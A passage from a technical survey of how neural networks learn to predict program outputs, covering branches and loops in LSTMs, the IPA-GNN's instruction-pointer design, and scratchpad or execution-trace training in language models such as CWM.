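| The same, but keeping only the harder half of earlier levels | Combined | 82.8% | 74.0% |

The strict easy-to-hard order had the lowest overall score of the four orders that Naïr and colleagues tested on all levels, which resembles the 2014 result. But the memory explanation doesn't fit the details very well. It predicts trouble with hard programs, and on those the strict order beat both shuffling and training on hard programs alone. It did worse than shuffling on medium programs, with 70.7% against 76.1%, and far worse on easy ones. Training no longer included either kind in its last third, and the network had probably partly forgotten them.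 The staged orders also had a small advantage, because Naïr and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the training time between stages and reported the best.

### Which programs the 2014 network got right

The paper's accuracy figures for programs combine all six operations, so they don't separate branches from loops. Its supplement lists individual programs with the networks' answers, which can be sorted by what each program has to do. The table covers 58 of these programs, answered by networks trained in the combined order.

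| What the program prints | Examples | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| A number given directly to `print` | 5 | 5 |
| A number from the text, selected by an if-else | 7 | 7 |
| A value that depends on the total of a loop | 11 | 0 |
| The result of other arithmetic | 35 | 4 |

The sample is small, and Zaremba and Sutskever don't say how they chose it. In this sample, the network got the answer right whenever it was already in the program's text, and otherwise almost always made at least one mistake. About a fifth of these programs can be answered by copying, so the chance rate of 8.3% per character is a very low baseline for the task as a whole.

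The network seems to have learned something about branches. In five of the seven if-else programs, both options are plain numbers, and the network chose the right one each time. Random guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time. But always choosing the number after `else` would have been right in four of the five, so the evidence that the network actually compares values is weaker than the 3% figure implies.

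Programs that do arithmetic after a branch add a little evidence about whether the network picks the correct branch. One program selects 8639 over 2578, subtracts 2590 and adds 342, giving 6391. The network answered 6105. The other branch would have given 330, so even the first digit of the network's answer, which it predicts without help, fits only the correct branch.

Arithmetic was the main weakness. Five of the examples with the length set to 6 only add two numbers, and the network got all five wrong. A network with the same architecture, trained only on addition, solved all ten of its published six-digit sums. An LSTM of this size can therefore learn to add six-digit numbers, but it failed to do so while also learning five other operations. Failure on loops could have the same cause, since a loop of this kind requires a multiplication and an addition on large numbers.

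Teacher forcing can hide a wrong branch as well as a wrong digit. One program prints 124798 or 576599 depending on which branch it takes, and the correct output is 576599. The baseline network predicted 1 as the first digit, so it was probably predicting the wrong branch's output. The scoring procedure then supplied the correct first digit, 5, and the network predicted the remaining digits, 76599, getting five of six right.

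None of the test programs appeared in training, but the same generator produced both sets with the same settings. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledge that they don't know how heavily the network relied on memorisation, and that finding out would require testing it on programs very different from the training ones. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer, trained on 16-line programs made only of variable assignments, that learned a special trick for answers located on the first line. The trick failed when programs were shorter or longer than 16 lines, so a test set of 16-line programs would not have exposed it.

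### Separate scores for addition, branches and full programs

Two papers from 2018 split the 2014 task into categories. In *Relational recurrent neural networks*, Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018) call the categories *addition*, *control* and *full program*. In their control example, x becomes 221 if `(411 if 918 > 314 else 680) + 321` is below 778, and 652 otherwise. The sum is 732, so the program prints 221. One of their full programs selects 28694 over 38662, adds 54926 to it five times and prints 303324.

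*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) used the same three categories. Both papers report results for numbers up to five digits long and nesting up to 2, and neither used teacher forcing during testing. The table shows the percentage of correct characters, with the percentage of fully correct answers in brackets where the paper reports it.

| Network | Source | Addition | Control | Full program |
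|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Santoro and colleagues | 99.8 | 97.4 | 66.1 |
| Differentiable neural computer | Santoro and colleagues | 99.4 | 83.8 | 69.5 |
| Relational memory core | Santoro and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.6 | 79.0 |
| LSTM | Dehghani and colleagues | 83 (11) | 68 (21) | 53 (12) |
| Transformer | Dehghani and colleagues | 100 (100) | 93 (66) | 71 (29) |
| Universal Transformer | Dehghani and colleagues | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 89 (63) |

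The differentiable neural computer is a recurrent network with a separate memory it can read and write. The relational memory core divides its memory into slots, which exchange information through attention after each character. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer weights repeatedly, like the looped transformers described earlier.

All six networks did worst on full programs when scored by character, but this doesn't show that loops are harder than branches, because neither paper has a category for loops alone. Full programs add loops, but they also combine more kinds of operation and involve larger totals. Santoro and colleagues had to cut the leading digits off some answers to keep them short. The control example ends by printing a number already in the text, which the 2014 examples suggest is much easier than calculating one.

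A fairer test would replace each loop with the equivalent multiplication and change nothing else. Accuracy would rise if the loop caused the errors and stay as low if the arithmetic did. Neither paper reports such a test.

Even whether addition or control is harder depends on the measure. Dehghani and colleagues' LSTM got 83% of characters right on addition and 68% on control, but 11% of whole answers right on addition and 21% on control. A single wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, while choosing the wrong branch tends to make most of the digits wrong at once.

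In the two LSTM rows, one network got 97.4% of characters right on control programs and the other got 68%, although the program settings were nominally the same. That gap is about as large as the one between control and full programs in Santoro and colleagues' results. The training probably differed. Santoro and colleagues tried several network sizes, reported the best scores, and found that networks usually did better when they trained both with and without teacher forcing. A low score in one category may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than the instructions in the programs.

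Comparisons within one paper are safer. The Universal Transformer solved every control program, while the ordinary transformer solved 66%, so a network that answers directly can handle if-else statements of this size. On full programs, the Universal Transformer gave 63% correct answers and the ordinary transformer 29%. The Universal Transformer repeats the same layer, which suits a task in which the same kind of step occurs many times, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that repetition caused the improvement.

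### A study in which branches were harder

Naïr and colleagues tested loops separately. They trained models with fewer than a million weights on six kinds of program and scored each kind on its own. They measured code complexity by averaging two standard software measures. One counts the independent routes through a program, and the other depends on how many operators and values it contains. The six kinds are listed here in order of complexity.

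| Kind of program | Complexity | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments with simple arithmetic | 0.85 | 96.7% |
| Assignments with advanced arithmetic | 0.98 | 87.3% |
| Simple for-loops | 1.0 | 83.7% |
| For-loops with arithmetic | 1.38 | 73.2% |
| Simple if-elif-else | 1.77 | 58.4% |
| If-elif-else with arithmetic | 3.5 | 50.3% |

The networks were much less accurate on branches than on loops, which Naïr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some features of a language are inherently harder to learn. But complexity could also explain the gap. In the table, accuracy falls at every step as complexity rises, and both kinds of branching program were more complex than either kind of loop program. The study included no branching and loop programs of equal complexity, so it can't separate the two effects.

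The complexity measure also ignores how many times a loop runs. It is based on the program's text, so a loop scores the same whether it runs three times or three hundred, while every condition and outcome in an if-elif-else statement adds to the score. If the loops in the dataset ran only a few times, the network had little repetition to handle.

This result doesn't really contradict the Universal Transformer's perfect control score. The programs came from a different generator, the models were tiny, and Naïr and colleagues sampled each output character from their main models at random according to its predicted probability. A model that gave each correct character a 95% probability would still get a four-character answer wrong nearly a fifth of the time. Always taking the most probable character would have avoided these errors.

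Specialised training matters a lot on such programs. In the same study, Code Llama, a general code model, got 39% of the hard programs right with 13 billion weights, while the best of the million-weight models got 74%. When Naïr and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight version of Code Llama on their data, it got 85% right across all levels, only six points above the best small model.

### Recent small models

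More recent projects often have small transformers write out the steps. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simplified programming language, and *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) does it for programs with if and while blocks.

*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (Webb and Ramapuram, 2026) describes Cadmus, the closest recent counterpart that still answers at once. Cadmus is a transformer with 280 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the 2014 LSTM, and was trained from scratch for less than $200. Its programs are strings of simple instructions such as `34+7=`, which adds 3 and 4 and checks whether the result equals 7. All the training programs were true statements. In the main test, the model reads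 two short calculations and must supply the comparison sign that makes the whole program true. It can do this reliably only by working out both results.

The reported tests isolate the comparison that decides which branch a program takes, but they contain no loops or if-else statements. The model chose the right sign every time when both results lay in the range it had trained on. When the two results were equal and outside that range, it was right only about 46% of the time. Webb and Ramapuram conclude that its representation of unfamiliar numbers is too imprecise to detect equality. A network with this weakness could handle `if x == y` perfectly on a test set that resembles its training data but take the wrong branch on larger numbers.

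CaaLM, a model with 1.5 billion weights, covers both conditionals and loops. Its developers report 50 correct answers out of 52 (96.2%) in several real and invented languages. They don't break the score down by instruction, and with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be below 90%. The training cost 82 cents, so they almost certainly started from an existing language model. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a network can learn from programs and outputs alone.

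## Networks built to follow a program's control flow

The networks in the previous section mostly received a program as a string of characters. They had to learn where a loop ends and which line follows a branch, as well as the arithmetic. *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Bieber, Sutton and colleagues, 2020) gives its network, the IPA-GNN, the program's control flow as part of the input. The network moves through the program line by line, much as an interpreter does. It is trained only on final answers, so it has to learn for itself what each line does and which way each branch goes.

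### The control-flow graph and the instruction pointer

A *control-flow graph* has a node for each line of a program and an arrow from each line to every line that could run next. Ordinary software can build this graph from the program's text without running the program. The paper's first example is a program with an if-statement inside a loop.

| Line | Instruction | Possible next lines |
|---|---|---|
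| 0 | `v0 = 23` | 1 |
| 1 | `v1 = 6` | 2 |
| 2 | `while v1 > 0:` | 3 or 8 |
| 3 | `v1 -= 1` | 4 |
| 4 | `if v0 % 10 <= 3:` | 5 or 7 |
| 5 | `v0 += 4` | 6 |
| 6 | `v0 *= 6` | 7 |
| 7 | `v0 -= 1` | 2 |
| 8 | Exit | 8 |

An interpreter's *instruction pointer*, or program counter, moves along these arrows. Only lines 2 and 4 branch. Line 2 checks whether any of the loop's six passes remain, and line 4 checks whether `v0 % 10`, the last digit of v0, is at most 3.

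| Pass | v0 before | Last digit at most 3? | v0 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Yes | (23 + 4) × 6 − 1 = 161 |
| 2 | 161 | Yes | (161 + 4) × 6 − 1 = 989 |
| 3 | 989 | No | 988 |
| 4 | 988 | No | 987 |
| 5 | 987 | No | 986 |
| 6 | 986 | No | 985 |

By then v1 is 0, so the pointer moves from line 2 to the exit. The whole run takes 31 steps, counting each condition check as one.

### From reading in order to choosing a branch

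Bieber and colleagues arrive at their design through three simpler recurrent networks. All three update a stored state h, a list of a few hundred numbers, in the same way:

new h = RNN(old h, current line)

They differ only in how they choose the current line. The *line-by-line* network reads the program once from top to bottom, so it reads lines 5 and 6 whether or not the condition holds, and reads the loop body only once. It may still learn to account for branches and repetition in that single pass, as the 2014 LSTM partly did.

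The *Trace RNN* reads the lines in the order the program executes them, so it would read all 31 steps of the example. It doesn't have to predict which line comes next, and the order also contains information about the values. Going from line 4 to line 5, for instance, means that the last digit of v0 is at most 3. Someone has to run the program first to get this order, so the network is useful only for comparison.

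The third network, the *Hard IP-RNN*, chooses its own path through the program. When a line has two possible successors, a small output layer scores each one, and the pointer moves to the one with the higher score. This is close to what an interpreter does, but gradient descent can't train the network to make this choice directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice the same and so doesn't show which change would improve it.

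### Splitting the state at a branch

The IPA-GNN replaces the choice with probabilities. At every step t, it stores a state h(t, n) for each line n and the probability p(t, n) that the pointer is at that line. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, and line 0 starts with probability 1. Each step consists of four calculations.

1. State proposal: a(t, n) = RNN(h(t − 1, n), line n)
2. Soft branch decision: b(t, n, m) = softmax of the scores computed from a(t, n)
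3. New state: h(t, m) = sum over n of p(t − 1, n) × b(t, n, m) × a(t, n)
4. New pointer: p(t, m) = sum over n of p(t − 1, n) × b(t, n, m)

The proposal is the network's version of the program state after line n. The softmax function turns the scores of the two possible next lines into probabilities that add up to 1. If a line has only one successor, b is 1. Both sums run over the lines n that have an arrow to line m.

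Suppose the pointer is entirely on line 4 during the first pass, when v0 is 23, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to line 5 and 0.1 to line 7. The correct probabilities would be 1 and 0. Line 5 then receives 0.9 times the proposal from line 4, and line 7 receives 0.1 times it. Assuming the network does the arithmetic correctly, and writing each state as the value it represents, we get the following steps.

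| Steps after the decision | Share of 0.9 | Share of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At line 5 with v0 = 23 | At line 7 with v0 = 23 |
| 2 | At line 6 with v0 = 27 | At line 2 with v0 = 22 |
| 3 | At line 7 with v0 = 162 | At line 3 with v0 = 22 |

The network is now following two runs of the program at once. When two routes reach the same line at the same step, it adds their weighted states together. If each state were a single number, a route with weight 0.9 and state 985 would combine with a route with weight 0.1 and state 975 to give 984, which is wrong for both. Real states are long lists of numbers and may keep the routes more distinct, but confident decisions avoid the problem. Bieber and colleagues found that the trained network often made nearly all-or-nothing decisions. With fully certain decisions, the IPA-GNN becomes the same as the Hard IP-RNN, and if those decisions are also correct,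 it becomes the Trace RNN.

The third formula differs from the printed one, which multiplies by a(t, m), the proposal of the line that receives the state. The printed index appears to be a mistake, because according to the accompanying text, each statement passes its own proposal to its successors. With the printed index, line 5 in our example would receive a proposal computed from its own empty state, and the value 23 would never reach it.

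### Training on short programs, testing on long ones

Bieber and colleagues used the IPA-GNN to test *systematic generalization*, success on programs longer or more complex than any in the training data. They trained on 5 million generated programs of at most 10 lines and tested on 4,500 longer ones, 500 at each length from 20 to 100 lines in steps of 10. They chose each network's settings by its accuracy on 10-line programs, so the longer programs didn't influence the choice.

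The network had to predict the last three digits of v0's final value, so a uniformly random guess would be right one time in a thousand. The programs add, subtract or multiply by a single digit, and every if-statement tests only the last digit of v0. The network therefore needs to remember only the last three digits of v0, however large the number becomes. The only other variables are loop counters.

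Two of the comparison networks each replace one part of the IPA-GNN with its counterpart from the gated graph neural network (GGNN), a general design in which neighbouring nodes of a graph repeatedly exchange information. *NoControl* has no pointer, so every line sends its state to all its neighbours at full strength. *NoExecute* replaces the recurrent network that processes each line with the GGNN's simpler update.

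| Network | Follows the pointer | Full programs | One line hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace RNN | Given the true route | 66.4% | Not tested |
| IPA-GNN | Yes | 62.1% | 29.1% |
| NoExecute | Yes | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Line-by-line RNN | No | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| NoControl | No | 28.1% | 8.1% |
| GGNN | No | 16.0% | 5.7% |

On programs as short as those in training, the line-by-line network was almost as accurate as the IPA-GNN. As the programs grew longer, every baseline lost accuracy faster than the IPA-GNN, so most of the difference between the two networks showed up only on longer programs.

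Knowing a program's execution path isn't enough to predict its output reliably. The Trace RNN didn't have to make any branch decisions, but it still got a third of the programs wrong, so its mistakes must come from processing the lines or from remembering the result. Even a very low error rate per step could cause this many failures on long runs.

Longer programs aren't necessarily harder in every way. The generator limits each loop to nine passes in both training and testing, so the test doesn't show what happens when a single loop runs longer than any in training. The generator also allows the line `v0 *= 0`, which sets `v0` to zero. If a program always reaches such a line near its end, nothing before it affects the answer, and a hundred-line program may need no more work than a short one. The paper doesn't report how many test programs were like this.

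Average accuracy can also hide a failure on one kind of program. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* trained a transformer on programs where finding the answer took at most four hops from one variable to another. The model remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, except when the answer was on one of the first two lines, where its accuracy fell as the chains grew longer.

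In the last column of the table, the network sees the program with one line hidden and must predict the output of the original. A network that can do this could help program-writing software judge whether an unfinished draft is worth completing. Bieber and colleagues illustrate the task with four programs, and the IPA-GNN got the first three right. In the first two, the hidden line is in a branch that the program doesn't take. In the third, it is `v0 *= 1`, which changes nothing. The network got the fourth wrong, where the hidden line subtracts 6. A network that skipped hidden lines would have produced the same four results, so these examples are no evidence that the IPA-GNN can guess what a missing line does.

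NeurIPS (2020), the conference where the paper appeared, published the paper's reviews alongside it. One reviewer questioned the choice of the GGNN as a baseline, since it wasn't designed for this task, and found it strange to stop training after three passes through the data. Another asked for a comparison with graph attention networks, which weight the information arriving from different neighbours. The final paper describes training one with extra tuning, but it never reached competitive accuracy.

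That second reviewer also asked whether renaming the variables would change the network's answers. The paper doesn't test this. Renaming a loop counter would probably do little harm, because the generator picks counter names at random from v1 to v9. But the network has only ever had to report the value of v0.

### Fewer steps than the program takes

The IPA-GNN has a step limit for each program, high enough to follow every route through a loop twice. Each line adds one step to the limit if it is outside any loop, two if it is inside one loop, and four if it is inside two nested loops. Each loop's condition adds a little more for the final check. The limit for the example program is 15 steps, but running the program takes 31.

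Bieber and colleagues imposed the limit to make the network learn shortcuts. Real programs can run for thousands or millions of steps. Training a network through that many would take a lot of memory and time, and would weaken the training signal, which has to travel back through every step. Most programs in the training set needed 16 steps or fewer, although the network used well over 100 on some test programs.

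The step limit prevents the network from executing many loops exactly, step by step. If the network made every branch decision correctly on the example, it would run out of steps as it entered the third pass. The answer comes from the state stored at the exit line, and almost nothing would have reached that line. To output 985, the network has to leave the loop early and account for the missing passes in some other way.

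In one example from Bieber and colleagues, the pointer goes through the body of a loop once, although the program runs it seven times. Each pass subtracts 9 from v0, so the multiplication shortcut would be to subtract 63 once. The example shows only where the pointer went, so we can't tell whether the network computed 63.

Shortcuts are harder to find when a loop's body contains a branch. In the six-pass example, v0 is 989 after two passes, and subtracting 1 for each of the remaining four gives the right answer. If v1 started at 9 instead, v0 would reach 983 after the eighth pass, and the ninth would take the other branch and calculate (983 + 4) × 6 − 1 = 5921, so the correct last three digits would be 921. Subtracting 1 for each of the last seven passes would give 982. A valid shortcut for this loop would have to account for when the last digit reaches 3.

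This complicates what the generalization test can establish. Bieber and colleagues present it as a sign of whether networks are "getting it right for the right reasons", because they have learned something about the meaning of the language. The results support a modest version of that claim. The IPA-GNN learned effects of individual lines that often carried over to programs up to ten times longer than any in training, which would be difficult with memorised answers. But its step limit prevents it from carrying out long loops exactly as the language defines them. Its accuracy on loops that run more than twice must therefore depend on shortcuts, and the paper doesn't separate exact shortcuts from those that work only on familiar loops.

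The IPA-GNN also beat the Trace RNN at some program lengths, even though it had to predict its own path through the program. Taking fewer steps may have helped, since each step can introduce an error, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Separate networks for the parts of a loop

In *Using Structured Input and Modularity for Improved Learning*, Sura, Chen and Sung (2019) built the structure of loops into a network in another way. Their input has three kinds of symbol, marking the start of a loop, the end of a loop and a block of ordinary instructions. Each symbol comes with a number, such as how many instructions the block contains. A separate small LSTM processes each kind of symbol, and the three pass a shared state from one to the next as they work through the sequence.

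The network had to predict a weighted count of instructions, in which each instruction counts once for each loop around it. If a loop contains 10 instructions and an inner loop with 20 more, the correct total is 10 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 50. The LSTM for loop starts could learn to add 1 to the current depth, the one for loop ends to subtract 1, and the one for blocks to add the number of instructions times the depth. An ordinary LSTM has to learn all three operations with the same weights.

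With 2,500 training examples, the modular network came within 5% of the correct total on 96% of programs. The ordinary network did so on 67%, although it was larger and Sura and colleagues had tuned it carefully. The programs had up to five levels of nesting in both training and testing, so the experiment measures how efficiently the network learns and doesn't test deeper nesting.

The weighted count is also simpler than the number of instructions a program executes. If the outer loop in our example runs three times and the inner one runs four times on each pass, the program executes 3 × 10 + 3 × 4 × 20 = 270 instructions. Sura and colleagues tried ordinary LSTMs on counts of this kind and found that accuracy dropped as loop nesting deepened from one level to three. They deliberately left the multiplication out of the main comparison, so we don't know whether the modular design would have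 helped with it.

Sura and colleagues also labelled every block with its depth and gave the labelled sequence to an ordinary LSTM, which then performed almost as well as the modular network. Most of the difficulty must have been in working out the depth, then. They point out that this labelling is impractical for real tools, since each new kind of analysis would need its own labels.

### How much credit belongs to the graph

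The control-flow graph gave the IPA-GNN a large part of the language's rules. In the six-pass example, the network didn't have to learn that line 7 leads back to line 2, or that a false condition on line 4 leads to line 7. It had to choose between next lines at only two of the eight instructions. It still had to learn what each line does to v0 and how to evaluate the conditions, because the graph contains no values.

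*Neuro-Symbolic Execution of Generic Source Code* (2023) acknowledges the same division of labour in its own system. A conventional parser handles Python's grammar, so the neural network that carries out the instructions never has to learn it. This is sensible for a practical tool, since parsers are reliable and fast, but it means the system's success is evidence only about a network's ability to learn the parts left to it.

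Yet the graph alone was of little use. The GGNN received the same graph and scored only 16.0%, half the score of the line-by-line network, which didn't use the graph. Adding the pointer to the GGNN raised its accuracy by 34.7 percentage points, and adding the recurrent network raised it by 12.1. Together with the original 16.0%, these gains come to 62.8%, close to the IPA-GNN's 62.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the state along one route through the graph, as an interpreter does, instead of spreading it to all neighbours.

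The advantage was much smaller on programs written by people. *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (Bieber, Goel and colleagues, 2022) trained an extended IPA-GNN on Python competition programs to predict whether a program would crash and with what kind of error. About half of the test programs ran without an error. When both networks were given a description of the program's expected input, the extended IPA-GNN was right 71.6% of the time and an LSTM 68.1%. The instruction pointer may have helped less because the task differs from output prediction, and a network can often recognise a likely error without following the run.

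The pointer helped find the line where a program would crash, even though the training data gave only the kind of error. Given the same description of the input, the extended IPA-GNN identified the right line in 64.7% of failing programs, and the best transformer baseline did so in 48.9%. Compared with overall accuracy, this result is better evidence that the pointer often follows something like the program's real execution.

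*CodeFlow* (Le, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a later system, combines the graph with more detailed training data. Its network makes soft branch decisions and was trained on records of which lines real runs visited. It predicted the exact set of visited lines for 75.2% of programs, compared with 68.1% for the general language model GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't show how much the graph helped, because CodeFlow was also trained specifically for this task.

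Language models can also receive the control-flow graph as a picture. *VisualCoder* (Le, Truong-Vinh and colleagues, 2024) added an image of the graph to questions from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 79.6% to 82.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 68.5% to 70.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 40.8% to 44.0% for a smaller open model. These models can already work out much of a short function's layout from its text, which would explain the small gains.

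Other designs keep the repeated step and leave out the graph. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) applies one shared network to each position of a program in turn, updating a stored state, so it can handle programs of different lengths. Its programs are sequences of learned codes with no branches for a pointer to follow. Xu and colleagues trained a standard transformer, which has no built-in control flow, on the written execution steps of random programs. The trained model correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication. A network can therefore learn to follow control flow without a supplied graph if its training data shows the steps.

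## Models trained on execution traces

Researchers can also teach control flow through the training text, without building it into the network. In trace prediction, each training example contains a program, its input, a trace of the steps an interpreter recorded while running it, and the output. The network is usually an ordinary transformer language model. At test time, it receives only the program and input and generates the trace, which ends with its answer.

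### One loop as a trace

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small function that doubles its input twice. The function's trace for the input 6 is as follows.

| Line executed | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| `v0 += 0` | v0 = 6 |
| `v4 = 2` | v0 = 6, v4 = 2 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 6, v4 = 2 |
| `v4 -= 1` | v0 = 6, v4 = 1 |
| `v0 *= 2` | v0 = 12, v4 = 1 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 12, v4 = 1 |
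| `v4 -= 1` | v0 = 12, v4 = 0 |
| `v0 *= 2` | v0 = 24, v4 = 0 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 24, v4 = 0 |
| `return v0` | output = 24 |

In each row, the model predicts which line runs next and what the variables contain afterwards. After each `while` line, it makes the branch decision by writing either `v4 -= 1` or `return v0`. A model using direct prediction must produce 24 at once, while a model writing this trace only has to double a number, subtract 1 or compare a number with 0 at each step. It must also copy the unchanged values correctly each time.

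### Direct answers and the first scratchpads

Large language models were bad at predicting program output directly in 2021. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested a model with 137 billion weights on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems, each with a description in words, a correct program and three examples of inputs and outputs. The model had to predict the output for one input, and the researchers varied what else was in the prompt.

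| Shown to the model | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Program only | 16.4% |
| Description only | 17.6% |
| Two other examples only | 27.2% |
| Description and two examples | 28.6% |
| Program and two examples | 28.8% |

The program was no more useful to the model than a description in words, even though the program completely determines the output. Adding it to the two examples raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. A model that executed the code should have gained much more, so this model was probably guessing from the pattern in the examples. Further training on output prediction raised the program-only score to 20.8%, but didn't help when the model was also given examples.

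Nye and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had a model of the same size write traces, which they called *scratchpads*. They first adapted the artificial programs from the IPA-GNN study, keeping while-loops, if-statements and small numbers. They used 400 programs for training and 200 for testing, each with three inputs between 0 and 9.

| Preparation | Direct prediction | Scratchpad |
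|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Further training on the 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% depends on a change in the scoring that the 41.5% did not need. With only examples in the prompt, the model kept calling the final value `v0`, although the scoring required `output`. Its score would have been roughly zero under the original rule, so the researchers checked the value of `v0` instead. That seems reasonable, since the mistake was in the label.

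Real Python required much more data. The model could write at most 512 tokens, so Nye and colleagues kept only the 212 of 500 MBPP test problems whose traces fit. They counted a problem as solved if the model got all three outputs right.

| Training data | Direct prediction | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
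| All of these, plus competition programs and single lines of code | Not reported | 26.6% |

The 17,000 extra programs were the model's own attempts at the training problems. Many may have been wrong, but an interpreter can still record a correct trace of a wrong solution. The last row adds about 670,000 traces of competition programs and 9 million examples of what a single line does to some variables. Direct prediction has no score in that row, so the fair comparison is in the middle row, 17.3% against 5.1%.

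Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, created varied programs by making small edits to competition programs, such as replacing `<=` with `>`, changing a constant or reversing a loop. The edited programs look almost the same as the originals but run differently, which should make surface patterns less useful. They trained their model, CodeExecutor, first on single lines, then on tutorial examples and finally on the edited programs. On competition problems it had not seen, it predicted the right output 48.1% of the time and wrote a completely correct trace 33.4% of the time.

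Two programmers then checked 50 of CodeExecutor's traces line by line. The model handled 57 of 60 conditional statements and 21 of 25 loops correctly. In the loops it got wrong, it ran the wrong number of passes. It handled only 10 of 19 operations on strings (pieces of text, such as `'abc'`) correctly. The counts are small, but larger models have the same weakness with strings.

### How much of the state to write down

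Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, whose Collatz example appeared earlier, studied what a trace should contain. They collected about 300,000 Python functions and created around six inputs for each, partly with a language model and partly with *fuzzing*, which tries many automatically generated inputs. Running the functions on these inputs produced over 1.5 million traces. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights, on these traces and called the method Execution Tuning.

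They compared three ways to record a run.

| Format | What the model writes at each step | What it can look back at |
|---|---|---|
| Full scratchpad | The line and all the variables | The program and every earlier step |
| Compact scratchpad | The line and the variables that changed | The program and every earlier step |
| Dynamic scratchpad | A complete new state | The program and the latest state |

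A dynamic scratchpad must contain everything the rest of the run depends on, including things Python doesn't store in a variable. In a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, for instance, the model can't tell from the current item `'a'` whether it is on the first pass or the last. The researchers therefore added a pass count to the state.

They also varied the size of the steps. Python translates each line into smaller instructions, called *bytecode*, before running it. The line `return text.find(",")` becomes five instructions, which fetch the text, fetch its `find` method, fetch the comma, make the call and return the result. A bytecode-level trace shows the state after each instruction, including the temporary values on the stack.

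The next table gives each model's share of correct outputs on CRUXEval's short Python functions and on just under 100 MBPP functions with nested loops. The last column shows how many of nine starting numbers each model got right on the Collatz function.

| Format | CRUXEval | Nested loops | Collatz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 |
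| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by bytecode | 73.5% | 78.5% | Not reported |

Every kind of trace beat direct prediction on both benchmarks. On CRUXEval, the line-level dynamic model predicted 96.3% of single states correctly, and its correct runs took 8.3 lines on average. If errors were independent, 8.3 steps at that accuracy would all succeed about 73% of the time, which is almost exactly the model's score. The bytecode model predicted 98.8% of single states correctly but needed about 39 steps, so its higher accuracy per step barely helped on CRUXEval. Splitting a line into bytecode instructions doesn't help when the hard part is a built-in string method, because the whole method still runs in one instruction. Splitting helped more on the nested loops, where lines often contain several calculations.

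The formats that keep the history did better on CRUXEval than the dynamic scratchpad, mainly because they make strings easier to process. A model stepping through a string can use the previous pass to see which character it has reached. With a dynamic scratchpad, it must count from the beginning every time.

Keeping the history seems to hurt on long runs. Like the SUBLEQ transformer, the line-level dynamic model carries only the latest state from one step to the next. It handled the starting number 3038, on which direct prediction failed, by making 619 correct predictions in a row. On a program that simulates a 4-bit binary counter, its longest successful run took 14,055 steps. The model made errors on 3.7% of steps on CRUXEval, and at that rate it would have almost no chance of getting through even 200 steps, so its error rate on the counter's simple, repetitive instructions must have been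 far lower.

### Meta's Code World Model

In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) included traces much earlier in a model's training and on a much larger scale. Their 32-billion-weight Code World Model, or CWM, first learned from 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then from a further 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which were execution traces and records of software agents at work. The traces came from over 120 million Python functions, from solutions to competition problems, and from the tests of real software projects. The team then fine-tuned the model on instructions and reasoning before training it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions to problems.

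A CWM trace is similar to a compact scratchpad. It alternates between the local variables and the next line of code, with separators in between. Two dots stand for any value that hasn't changed. If a line changes y from 2 to 6 and leaves a and b unchanged, the model writes 6 for y and two dots for each of a and b.

Training on traces can evidently make a model much better at predicting what code does without making it better at writing code. To measure the effect of the traces, the researchers trained smaller models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but made almost no difference to fixing bugs in real software (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). Execution Tuning brought only slight gains in writing code, and the share of programming problems solved by Nye and colleagues' model fell from 62% to 54%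 after trace training.

CWM can answer the same CRUXEval question in several ways.

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| At once, as an ordinary question | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| At once, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| After writing a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| After reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Within the trace format, writing out the steps raised the same model's score on the same functions by almost 30 percentage points. Reinforcement learning then raised the score for reasoning in words by 11 points and left the other scores almost unchanged. Reasoning in words took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. Unlike a strict trace, it also lets the model skip repetitive passes or recheck a doubtful step.

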